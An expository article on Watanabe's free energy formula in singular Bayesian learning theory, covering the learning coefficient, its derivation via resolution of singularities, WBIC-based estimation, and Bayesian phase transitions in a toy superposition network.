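# Watanabe's free energy formula and the learning coefficient

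## What does the Bayes free energy measure, and why is counting parameters not enough?

Watanabe's free energy formula is a theorem of Bayesian statistics about models in which many different parameter settings make the same predictions. Nearly all neural networks are models of this kind. Sumio Watanabe proved the formula in stages between 1999 and 2010. It describes how the Bayes free energy, a score for how well a whole model accounts for a data set, grows with the size of the data set. The classical approximation to that score adds the same penalty for each parameter. Watanabe's formula replaces half the parameter count with a geometric quantity, the learning coefficient λ, which is often much smaller.

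The theorem concerns Bayesian learning, which gives every parameter setting a weight and updates the weights as data arrive. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single setting to reduce the loss. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, Levine (2026) says a central open question is whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

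### The free energy as a score

A model p(x|w) is a family of probability distributions for an observation x, one for each setting w of d real-valued parameters. A prior φ(w) spreads probability over the settings before any data arrive. The data X_1, …, X_n are independent draws from a true distribution q(x), which the modeller does not know. The average log loss

L_n(w) = −(1/n) [log p(X_1|w) + … + log p(X_n|w)]

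measures how badly the setting w fits the sample, and L(w) is its expected value under q. Let w_0 be a setting that minimises L(w). The error K(w) = L(w) − L(w_0) is then zero at w_0 and never negative. If some setting reproduces q exactly, K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p(x|w), the standard measure of how far a model's distribution lies from the truth.

The probability of the whole sample under w is e^(−nL_n(w)). Multiplying this by the prior and rescaling the result to a total of one gives the posterior, the Bayesian learner's distribution over settings after n observations. The rescaling constant is the probability that the model assigns to the data, averaged over the prior, and the Bayes free energy is minus its logarithm:

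F_n = −log ∫ e^(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

Two models of a coin illustrate this. Model A has no parameters and gives heads probability 1/2. Model B has one parameter, the probability of heads, with a uniform prior. For a particular sequence of ten tosses with nine heads, A assigns probability 1/1024 and B assigns 1/110, so their free energies are 6.93 and 4.70. For a sequence with five heads, B's probability drops to 1/2772 and its free energy rises to 7.93, worse than A's 6.93, even though B includes the fair coin as one of its settings. B does worse because its probability is an average over all its settings, including those that fit badly. This averaging penalizes complexity without a separate penalty term.

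A lower free energy means the data support the model more strongly. Someone who thought A and B equally likely beforehand should, after the nine heads, favour B by e^(6.93−4.70), or about nine to one. Lower is also better on average even if neither model is true. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows that the expected value of F_n is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the sample and the model's, plus an entropy term that is the same for every model. The model with the lowest expected free energy is therefore the one whose distribution for the whole sample is closest to the true one.

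The score can also be interpreted in terms of description length. Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that, for computable models, −log M is at most F_n plus a constant. Here M is the Solomonoff distribution, a sum over all computer programs whose output begins with the data, with shorter programs given more weight.

### Half a log n for each parameter

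The integral in F_n is rarely tractable. In 1978 the statistician Gideon Schwarz published the approximation now known as the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Its usual derivation assumes that there is a single best setting, and that the Hessian of the error there (the matrix of second derivatives) is invertible, so that the error rises in every direction like the sides of a bowl. Close to the best-fitting setting ŵ one can then write

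nL_n(w) ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀ J (w − ŵ),

where J is the Hessian. The exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian, and its integral has a closed form: the free energy integral becomes e^(−nL_n(ŵ)) φ(ŵ) (2π/n)^(d/2) (det J)^(−1/2). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + terms that do not grow with n.

BIC keeps the first two terms. Levine explains the second in terms of volume. The posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2) around the best parameter setting. The prior probability of that ball is of order n^(−d/2), and its negative logarithm is (d/2) log n. With 10,000 observations, the data determine each parameter to within about 0.01, and each parameter adds 4.61 to the free energy.

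### One zero weight leaves another free

The smallest two-layer network has one hidden unit and computes f(x) = a tanh(bx), where b is the first-layer weight, a is the second-layer weight, and tanh is an S-shaped function through the origin. Suppose the model predicts y = f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance one, and the true function is f = 0, so the data are noise alone. The network matches the true function whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form two crossing lines in the (a, b) plane.

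Both of BIC's assumptions fail here. There is no single best setting, and the error stays at zero along either line, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. At the crossing point every second derivative is zero, so there is no quadratic bowl. For bounded weights, the error K lies between two constant multiples of a²b², so we can analyze a²b² in place of K for this network.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameter settings always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is always positive definite, and singular otherwise. The Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive the predicted distribution is to small changes in the parameters; at a setting that reproduces the true distribution, it equals the Hessian of K. Mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models are singular. *The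 Loss Kernel* (2025) states that neural networks of virtually any architecture are singular too, and Watanabe's web page *singular learning theory* states that most eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix are zero in deep learning. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, conclude that the Gaussian approximation behind BIC is inappropriate for neural networks.

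Leaving out redundant parameters sometimes fixes the count. For example, a unit with the ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs and blocks negative ones, computes the same function if we multiply its incoming weight by any α > 0 and divide its outgoing weight by α. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives this symmetry as its example of a singular model. The symmetry makes one direction per unit redundant, so we can subtract one parameter per unit from the count.

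The repair fails where the set of equivalent settings changes shape. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) studies this problem in LoRA, a practically important case. LoRA is the standard method for fine-tuning large networks with fewer resources. It freezes a weight matrix and learns an update BA, the product of two thin matrices. Many pairs (B, A) give the same update, and how many do so depends on the rank of BA, so pieces of different dimension meet. The one-unit network has a simpler version of the same problem at the point where its two lines cross, because neither weight can be singled out there as the redundant one.

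### Measuring the room around the optimum

BIC's penalty came from a volume, and volumes still make sense when there is no bowl. Let v(ε) be the prior probability of all settings with K(w) ≤ ε. For the analytic models that the theory covers, as ε goes to zero,

v(ε) ∼ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

with c a positive constant. The exponent λ, a positive rational number, is the learning coefficient; algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m, between 1 and d, is the multiplicity. In a regular model the region K ≤ ε is an ellipsoid of radius about √ε, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. A smaller λ means that the region shrinks more slowly and near-optimal settings are more plentiful.

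Levine compares two error functions. For K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, the region K ≤ ε is an interval of length 2√ε, or a fraction √ε of the whole, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. For K = a²b² on the square with both weights between −1 and 1, the region |ab| ≤ √ε is a cross whose arms narrow away from the centre. For each a, |b| can be at most √ε/|a| or 1, whichever is smaller. Integrating over a gives a fraction √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε) of the square. λ is still 1/2, although d = 2, and the extra logarithm makes m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 the cross fills 5.6 per cent of the square, while the region for a regular two-parameter error, a² + b², fills less than 0.01 per cent.

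In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* (1999), Watanabe calculated λ = 2/3 and m = 1 for the network with two hidden units and four weights, again with a zero function as the truth. Counting parameters would give λ = d/2 = 2. Matching the correct λ would take 4/3 "effective parameters", which is not a whole number.

The coefficient also depends on the true function and the prior. If the true function is a_0 tanh(b_0 x) with neither weight zero, the one-unit network has two isolated best settings, (a_0, b_0) and (−a_0, −b_0). The loss rises quadratically in every direction around each, so λ returns to 1. In the 2022 review, Watanabe notes that λ ≥ d/2 under Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that vanishes at singularities. With a prior that is positive there, λ never exceeds d/2.

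This dependence on the true distribution leaves room for a serious objection from *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, a LessWrong post which disputes both that machine learning models are singular in the limit of infinite data and that λ controls their free energy and generalisation. Exact symmetries such as ReLU rescaling hold at every sample size, so it is hard to deny that networks with them are singular. But one can account for such symmetries by subtracting the redundant parameters from the count. The larger reductions in the tanh examples occur because the true distribution needs fewer units than the network has, and the theorem does not settle whether this is ever exactly true of a large network trained on natural data.

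### The formula

Watanabe's theorem is

F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

The first term is the loss on the sample at the best available setting. It grows in proportion to n, so if two models differ in their best achievable loss, that difference eventually outweighs the other terms. The second term is the penalty for complexity, with λ where BIC has d/2. The third reduces that penalty when the multiplicity m is greater than 1, and vanishes when m = 1. O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. Roughly, the logarithms arise because n observations cannot distinguish settings whose error is below about 1/n. The penalty is therefore about −log v(1/n), which the volume law turns into λ log n − (m−1) log log n.

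The proof requires a bounded parameter region and a log likelihood that is analytic in the parameters. It also requires a noise condition, which is that the mean square of log[p(x|w_0)/p(x|w)] is at most a constant times K(w). Watanabe shows that the noise condition holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly or if the problem is regular. It can fail for a singular model that only approximates the true distribution, as is usual for neural networks trained on real data.

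The table compares the penalties at n = 10,000, where log n = 9.21 and log log n = 2.22. The last column gives −log ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw under a uniform prior, which is the true penalty without sampling noise.

| Error K | d | λ | m | BIC's penalty | Watanabe's penalty | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.73 |
| a² + b² | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9.21 | 9.21 | 9.45 |
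| a²b² | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 9.21 | 2.38 | 3.01 |

For a²b², BIC is 6.2 higher than the value computed from the integral, so it understates the probability of the data by a factor of about 500. The gap widens with more data because, as *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) points out, using d/2 in place of λ over-penalises a singular model by (d/2 − λ) log n to leading order. Watanabe's figure is off by 0.6, which is accounted for by the bounded remainder.

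When m exceeds 1, however, convergence to the limit is very slow. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) computes a quantity for the error u²v² with a Gaussian prior that tends to λ = 1/2 as the scale (the counterpart of n) increases. At a scale of 10,000 it was still 0.43, and by Cai's correction term it would reach 0.49 only at a scale of around 10^41. Estimates of λ from finite samples will probably have similar errors.

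### The same coefficient in prediction

A Bayesian learner predicts the next observation by averaging p(x|w) over the posterior. Let G_n be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to that prediction. When the model can represent the truth,

E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n),

where the last term is negligible beside 1/n. The link to the free energy is short. The expected error at n equals the increase in expected free energy from n to n + 1, apart from the entropy of the data, and λ log(n+1) − λ log n is about λ/n. In 1999 Watanabe could draw this conclusion only on the assumption that the error has a regular large-sample expansion. The law that Ferry and colleagues now quote from Watanabe's 2009 book carries no such proviso. For the network with two hidden units it gives an expected error of 2/(3n), a third of the 2/n that a regular model with four parameters would have.

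*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) suggests that the success of deep networks may be an instance of this effect. This is a conjecture, because the law holds for predictions averaged over the posterior. Watanabe's 2022 review compares such averaging with choosing the single setting that fits the sample best. In singular models, the single setting has a lower loss on the training data but a higher loss on new data. A small λ by itself therefore guarantees nothing about a network trained to a single setting by gradient descent.

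### From 1999 to the 2009 book

In a 1999 conference paper, Watanabe proved the expansion for the average of F_n over samples, for models that can represent the truth. In the same paper, he proved that λ is at most d/2 and showed how to compute λ by resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates from algebraic geometry that makes the error locally a product of powers. A full-length journal paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (Watanabe, 2001), followed. The link to volume dates from the same period. In a grant report, KAKEN's *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, Watanabe reports that one can calculate predictive accuracy from the dimension of the volume of low-error settings.

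The 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, extended the expansion from the average of F_n to F_n itself, which varies randomly with the sample. A 2010 paper extended it to models that cannot represent the truth, provided the noise condition holds. Practitioners still could not determine λ, because it depends on the unknown q. The 2012 paper addressed this problem with WBIC, an estimate of the free energy that needs only the data and the model.

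## How is the formula derived, and how can λ be estimated from data?

Most of the derivation concerns an integral with no randomness in it. Let K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w_0) be the error of a setting w as measured on the sample. The factor e^(−nL_n(w_0)) does not depend on w, so it comes out of the free energy integral:

F_n = nL_n(w_0) − log ∫ e^(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

This gives the first term of the formula, and the other terms must come from the integral. It is easiest to first replace K_n with its expected value K, then restore the noise afterwards.

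### From a volume to a power of n

The integrand now depends on w only through K(w), so one can integrate over error levels t instead of over parameters. With v(t) the prior probability of all settings with K(w) ≤ t,

∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ e^(−nt) v′(t) dt.

The exponential suppresses every level much above 1/n, so only the behaviour of v near zero matters. There the volume law gives v′(t) ≈ cλ t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1). Substituting t = s/n turns the integral into

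cλ n^(−λ) ∫ e^(−s) s^(λ−1) (log n − log s)^(m−1) ds.

For large n, log s is negligible compared with log n. The integral over s then reduces to the gamma function Γ(λ), and the result is cΓ(λ+1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a constant.

Convergence is slow when m exceeds 1 because log s was neglected. For the error a²b² at n = 10,000, adding the constant raises Watanabe's penalty from 2.38 to 3.20. Including log s as well lowers it to 3.01, the exact value, but this last correction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n.

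### Resolving the singularity

The volume law itself still needs a proof, and the difficulty is that the set where K = 0 can have crossings and cusps of any shape. Watanabe deals with them all at once by means of a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. One can always find new coordinates u, in a finite number of overlapping patches called charts, such that in each chart

K = u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d) and φ(w) dw = b(u) |u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)| du,

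where the k_j and h_j are whole numbers, possibly zero, and b is positive. The exponents h_j record how strongly the change of coordinates squeezes volume near u_j = 0, together with any zeros of the prior.

The coordinates now separate. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, defines λ as the smallest z at which the integral of K^(−z) φ(w) becomes infinite. This agrees with the volume law, because the integral of t^(−z) v′(t) diverges at zero once z reaches λ. In a chart, each coordinate contributes a factor

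∫₀¹ u^(h−2kz) du = 1/(h + 1 − 2kz),

which becomes infinite at z = (h+1)/(2k). The smallest of these values, over all coordinates and charts, is therefore the learning coefficient:

λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j).

The minimum excludes coordinates with k_j = 0. If several coordinates in one chart attain the minimum, their factors diverge together, and each one after the first multiplies the volume by log(1/t). The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that attain the minimum in any single chart.

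Different resolutions of the same K have different charts and exponents, but they always give the same λ and m. Lin also shows that λ is the minimum of the values computed near each point of the parameter set, so the most degenerate optimal point determines λ for the whole model. The boundary of the parameter set can also affect λ. For the function xy² near the origin, Lin obtains 2/3 on the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y and 1/2 on the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x.

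### A worked example

Watanabe illustrates the procedure with

K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴.

Up to constant factors, this is the error of a small network that computes cx + a(bx + b²x²) when the true function is zero. The network has a direct connection with weight c and one hidden unit with a quadratic activation. K is zero when c = 0 and either a or b is zero, so the best settings again form two crossing lines.

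In one chart the new coordinates are a, b and c′, with c = ab(bc′ − 1). Then ab + c = ab²c′, and

K = a²b⁴c′² + a²b⁴ = a²b⁴(c′² + 1).

The factor c′² + 1 is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponents. The volume element is multiplied by the derivative of c with respect to c′, which is ab². The exponents are 2k = 2 and h = 1 for a, which gives (1+1)/2 = 1, and 2k = 4 and h = 2 for b, which gives (2+1)/4 = 3/4. The coordinate c′ has k = 0. Watanabe needs three more charts to cover the rest of the space, and their minima are 1, 1 and 3/4. Hence λ = 3/4 and m = 1, whereas counting parameters would give d/2 = 3/2.

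One can check the answer without algebraic geometry by estimating the volume of the region where K ≤ t. When a is close to 1, |ab + c| is at most √t and |b| is at most about t^(1/4) in this region, so the volume is of order t^(3/4) and the local value is 3/4. On the other line, where a = 0 and b ≠ 0, the error is quadratic in two directions and the local value is 1. The line b = 0 has the lower value, so λ = 3/4.

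### Why noise adds only a bounded term

For a single observation x, let f(x, w) = log[p(x|w_0)/p(x|w)]. K_n(w) is the average of f over the sample. Its random part could in principle be large, because a sum of n independent terms fluctuates by about √n. But Watanabe proves that in resolved coordinates f contains the factor u^k = u_1^(k_1) ⋯ u_d^(k_d), the square root of K. This gives

nK_n = nu^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u),

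where ξ_n is a random function with mean zero that converges to a Gaussian process as n grows. Now set t = nu^(2k). The right-hand side becomes t − √t ξ_n(u), apart from the sign of u^k, and n has dropped out. At the error levels that matter, the signal and the noise are both of order one. The noise multiplies the integral by a random factor that neither vanishes nor explodes, and the logarithm of that factor is the O_p(1) remainder.

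The same expression shows why the formula uses L_n at w_0 rather than at the maximum likelihood estimate ŵ, the setting that fits the sample best. Minimising t − √t ξ over t gives −ξ²/4, so ŵ improves on w_0 by about a quarter of the largest value of ξ_n(u)² along the optimal set. In a regular model that can represent the truth, the improvement averages d/2, and BIC can include it in its constant term. In a singular model, the maximum is taken over a continuum of optimal settings. The improvement is still bounded in probability, but Watanabe notes that it is much larger than d/2 and concludes that using ŵ is inappropriate for singular models.

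### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the parameter set is compact, with a boundary defined by analytic functions. The prior must be the product of a non-negative analytic function and a positive smooth one. The log likelihood ratio f must be analytic in w and have finite sixth moments. Activations such as tanh are analytic, but ReLU has a corner at zero, so the theorem does not automatically cover ReLU networks.

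The last assumption, relatively finite variance, is the noise condition that bounds the mean of f² by a multiple of K. It ensures that the fluctuations of K_n shrink along with K, which is necessary for n to cancel.

This condition fails if the model cannot represent the truth and two different distributions are equally good approximations to it. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, give an example in which the true curve rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back to 0. The model is a single sigmoid, σ(ax + b), which can follow the rise or the fall but not both. By symmetry, the settings (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71) have the same expected loss. On any actual sample, however, their total losses differ by a random amount of order √n, and the posterior concentrates on whichever happens to be lower. The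 expected free energy then becomes

nL(w_0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂−1) log log n + O(1),

with μ ≥ 0. When μ is positive, the new term outweighs the complexity penalty.

Exact ties of this kind are probably rare without a symmetry, so near-ties matter more in practice. If two solutions differ in expected loss by δ, the systematic gap nδ exceeds the random gap only once n reaches order 1/δ². Until then, the free energy behaves much as it would under a tie.

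### Estimating the free energy at one temperature

To turn the theorem into a method, Watanabe multiplies the log likelihood by an inverse temperature β. Let

F_n(β) = −log ∫ e^(−βnL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

so that F_n(0) = 0 and F_n(1) is the free energy. Differentiating in β gives the average of nL_n(w) over the tempered posterior, the distribution proportional to e^(−βnL_n(w)) φ(w). The free energy is therefore the integral of this average from β = 0 to β = 1. One could compute it by sampling at many temperatures, at great cost.

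A single temperature is enough, provided it is the right one. The average falls steadily as β rises, so it equals F_n at exactly one value β*. To locate β*, repeat the calculation over error levels with βn in place of n. The quantity s = βnK then has a density proportional to s^(λ−1) e^(−s), whose mean is λ. The average of nK is therefore about λ/β, and

average of nL_n ≈ nL_n(w_0) + λ/β.

At β = 1/log n, the right-hand side is nL_n(w_0) + λ log n, which matches the first two terms of the free energy. WBIC is the average at this temperature. In regular models, the difference between WBIC and BIC tends to zero.

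The same relation yields λ. Averages at two inverse temperatures β_1 and β_2 share the unknown nL_n(w_0), which cancels in the difference:

λ ≈ (average at β_1 − average at β_2) / (1/β_1 − 1/β_2).

### The reduced-rank test

Watanabe tried both estimates on reduced-rank regression, a linear model y = BAx + noise in which BA has rank at most H. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe had derived its exact learning coefficients in 2005. The test used six inputs, six outputs, a true rank of 3 and 100 datasets of 500 observations each. Watanabe fitted the model to each dataset with H from 1 to 6, drawing 2,000 parameter settings from the tempered posterior with the Metropolis algorithm, a standard random-walk sampler.

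| Fitted rank | d/2 | Exact λ | m | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation | Mean WBIC relative to rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.50 | 0.19 | +17,828.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 9.93 | 0.32 | +3,017.9 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 1 | 13.44 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 2 | 14.69 | 0.60 | +6.8 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 1 | 15.74 | 0.66 | +12.2 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 2 | 16.53 | 0.88 | +16.6 |

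WBIC was lowest at the true rank, 3, in all 100 datasets, but BIC would almost certainly have chosen rank 3 as well, because it penalises the larger ranks even more heavily. The estimates of λ are more informative. At rank 6 they average 16.53, close to the exact value of 17 and less than half of d/2. The averages at ranks 4 to 6 are slightly too low, by more than chance would explain over 100 datasets. Watanabe attributes this to terms smaller than log n, including the log log n term where m = 2.

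### Errors in WBIC and in estimates of λ

WBIC has a random error of U_n √(λ log n / 2), where U_n has mean zero and, if the model can represent the true distribution, variance below one. In the worked example with λ = 3/4 and n = 10,000, the error's standard deviation could be as high as 1.9, while the penalty λ log n is 6.9. The ratio of error to penalty shrinks only like 1/√(log n), so collecting more data hardly helps.

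This error vanishes in some models. If k_j is odd for a coordinate that attains the minimum, the noise term u^k ξ_n changes sign with u_j, and the contributions from positive and negative u_j cancel in the average. Reduced-rank regression always has this property, so Watanabe's test could not reveal the error. The worked example does not have it, because b enters K as b⁴ and k = 2 is even.

WBIC also has a systematic bias. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, shows that its expected value is

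E[nL_n(w_0)] + λ log n − ν,

where ν is a positive constant called the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the log likelihood of individual observations varies over the posterior. WBIC thus tends to be too low as a free energy, or equivalently to overestimate the probability of the data. The reduced-rank test is consistent with this. At rank 3, λ log n is 83.9 and ν should be 13.5, half the number of non-redundant parameters. WBIC exceeded the sample entropy by 71.1 on average, close to the difference of 70.4.

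Imai proposes to estimate ν from the same posterior samples and add it back. On a dataset of 42 pine specimens with two candidate regressions, the exact free energies are 310.13 and 301.70. WBIC gave 308.09 and 299.33, and the corrected version gave 310.10 and 300.83. The correction brought both values closer to the exact ones but made the difference between the models less accurate. The exact difference is 8.42, compared with 8.77 from WBIC and 9.27 from the corrected version. When two models have similar biases, these largely cancel in the difference without any correction.

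*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) takes the limit of the two-temperature estimator as the temperatures converge, which gives β² times the variance of nL_n over the tempered posterior. Imai compared the methods on a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to data from a single normal distribution, for which λ = 0.75. With 1,000 observations, the variance estimator averaged 0.764, with a standard deviation of 0.139. The two-temperature estimator averaged 0.777 when Imai sampled separately at each temperature, but 1.026 when Imai reweighted the samples from one temperature to approximate the other, a shortcut Watanabe had used in the reduced-rank test.

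Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, estimate λ by subtracting nT_n from WBIC and dividing by log n. Here nT_n is the total loss of the ordinary Bayesian prediction on the training data, which differs from nL_n(w_0) only by a bounded amount. On a Poisson mixture with λ = 0.75 and 750 observations, their estimates averaged 0.758 with variance 0.004, against 0.754 and 0.017 for Imai's method. Their method is also less sensitive to stray samples, because it uses an average instead of a variance, where deviations are squared. However, it requires a second sampling run, at β = 1.

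### Which values are known exactly

Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer devised a sharper criterion than WBIC, called sBIC, that uses exact values of λ. It averages over the simpler submodels that could contain the truth, using the exact λ for each. Its error in approximating the free energy stays bounded as the sample grows, and in Imai's simulations with 10 to 50 observations it chose the correct reduced-rank model more often than WBIC did. However, someone has to work out λ for each family of models before sBIC can be used.

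A recent addition is factor analysis, which explains correlations among p observed variables by k hidden factors. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, prove that if the truth has r ≤ k factors and is otherwise typical, then

λ = [p(k+2) + r(p−k+1)]/4 and m = 1.

With ten variables, three fitted factors and one true factor, λ is 14.5, while half the model's dimension is 18.5. At special covariance matrices, λ can be even lower.

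Among neural networks, exact values of λ are known for deep linear networks and some networks with one hidden layer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound for one-hidden-layer networks with general analytic activations, and describes it as a shopping problem. The budget is the number of input weights in the redundant units, and the number of items wanted is the number of their output weights. The prices are the powers that appear in the activation's Taylor series. For a tanh network with two hidden units, when the true function is zero, the budget is 2, two items are wanted, and there is one item at price 1 and one at price 3. The shopper buys the first item and a third of the second. The total, 4/3, is 2λ, so λ = 2/3, which is the value Watanabe found in 1999. The bound agrees with the known exact values whenever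 the network has one input, but it can be too high with two or more.

In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) studies networks whose activation is a power of its input. Let d be the number of parameters minus the number of symmetries. At functions that no smaller architecture can produce, λ equals d/2 if the derivative of the map from weights to functions has full rank d at every weight setting that gives the function. If the rank drops to r at some such setting inside the parameter region, λ is at most (d + r)/4. A crossing of two branches in the set of functions therefore does not lower λ by itself.

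General algorithms for resolving singularities can find λ in principle, but Drton and colleagues note that the computation is infeasible for statistical problems of practical size. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents a practical algorithm for very small models. It computes λ at a given point for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients, and its results can be used to calibrate sampling estimators. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) states that it is still unknown how λ depends on network size for larger networks.

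## When does the formula predict that a Bayesian learner will jump to a new solution?

The learning coefficient of a whole model comes from its most degenerate optimal setting, but that setting may not dominate the posterior until n is large. With less data, most of the posterior probability can lie around a setting with a higher loss. To compare the two settings, we need a separate free energy and learning coefficient for each.

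### A learning coefficient for one solution

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, restrict the volume law to a neighbourhood. Let w* be a local minimum of the expected loss L, with a small ball around it that contains no setting with a lower loss. As ε goes to zero, the volume of settings in the ball with L(w) − L(w*) < ε follows the law with its own multiplicity m(w*) and exponent λ(w*), called the local learning coefficient (LLC). When m(w*) = 1, the LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting when ε is halved. The loss w_1² + w_2² has an LLC of 1 at the origin, while the more degenerate w_1²w_2⁴ has an LLC of 1/4. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave the LLC unchanged.

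The local free energy F_n(U) of a region U around w* is minus the log of the free energy integral taken over U alone. Under the same conditions as before, Watanabe's formula applies to each region:

F_n(U) = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*)−1) log log n + O_p(1).

The posterior probability of U is e^(−F_n(U)) divided by e^(−F_n). The region with the lowest local free energy is therefore the most probable one.

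### The critical sample size

Suppose that solution A is simpler and solution B fits better. Write ΔL for the amount by which A's expected loss exceeds B's, and Δλ for the amount by which B's LLC exceeds A's. If one collects the remaining terms into a constant for each region, with difference Δc = c_B − c_A, then on average

F_n(A) − F_n(B) ≈ nΔL − Δλ log n − Δc.

A can therefore win at small n, but B must win eventually, because n outgrows log n. Without the constants, the two solutions are equally probable when

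n / log n = Δλ/ΔL.

A Bayesian phase transition occurs when most of the posterior moves from one region of parameter space to another. In a regular model, λ is d/2 for every solution, so the logarithmic terms cancel when comparing solutions, and only the loss and the constants matter.

If two solutions have the same loss on every sample, the simpler one, with the smaller λ, has the higher posterior probability at all large n, by odds of about n^Δλ. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use this case to compare two algorithms that both classify a training set of bracket sequences perfectly.

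### Six features in two dimensions

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, carried out the first detailed test of this prediction. Their network compresses six input features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each input has exactly one active feature, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. W has one column per feature, and each column can be plotted as an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss has critical points (points where its gradient is zero) at which the arrows form regular polygons.

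In the 6-gon, every feature has an arrow. The 5-gon represents five features and outputs zero for the sixth, and the error on that sixth feature accounts for four fifths of its loss. A variant called 5+ always outputs the sixth feature's average value, 1/12.

| Solution | LLC | Loss | Prior constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| 5+ | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

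Each of these LLCs is half the number of independent directions that raise the loss. The network has 18 parameters: twelve weights and six biases. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so at most 17 directions can raise it, which gives an LLC of at most 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which frees three more parameters and lowers the LLC by 3/2. Counting works here because the equally good settings around each of these polygons form a smooth surface with no crossings.

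For the 5-gon and 6-gon, Δλ = 1.5 and ΔL = 0.02055, so n / log n = 73 and the critical sample size is about 445. Chen and colleagues use a standard normal prior and include a constant for it in the free energy. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so the prior density there is lower, which adds 2.75 to its free energy. This raises their predicted critical sample size to 601.

To test the prediction, they sampled from the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, using ten datasets at each sample size and six chains per dataset. They classified each sample by the number of corners of its polygon and the number of positive biases. The 6-gon became more common than the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. The 5+ solution remained rare, as expected for a solution with the same LLC as the 6-gon and a higher loss. With five features instead of six, the samples also showed the predicted transition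 from a 4-gon to a 5-gon.

The sampler works only over a limited range of n. Below n = 400, many samples lie far from any known polygon, which makes the classification unreliable. At n = 4,000, most chains stay near the polygon where they started, so the proportion of chains near each polygon no longer reflects the posterior.

### A factor of one half

The predicted 601 matches the observed 600–700 less closely than it appears to. Chen and colleagues give a density proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²) for both the model and their sampler. Its negative logarithm contains half the squared error, but the losses in the table are the whole squared error. With the density as written, ΔL should be 0.01028, and the predictions roughly double.

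| Constants | Critical n, published loss | Critical n, halved loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 445 | 1,010 |
| Prior constant only | 601 | 1,317 |

The sampling code may have omitted the ½, in which case the crossing at 601 stands. Otherwise, the remaining constants must account for the difference. For the crossing to be at 650 with the halved loss, they would have to bring the total to about 3.0 in the 6-gon's favour, instead of 2.75 against it.

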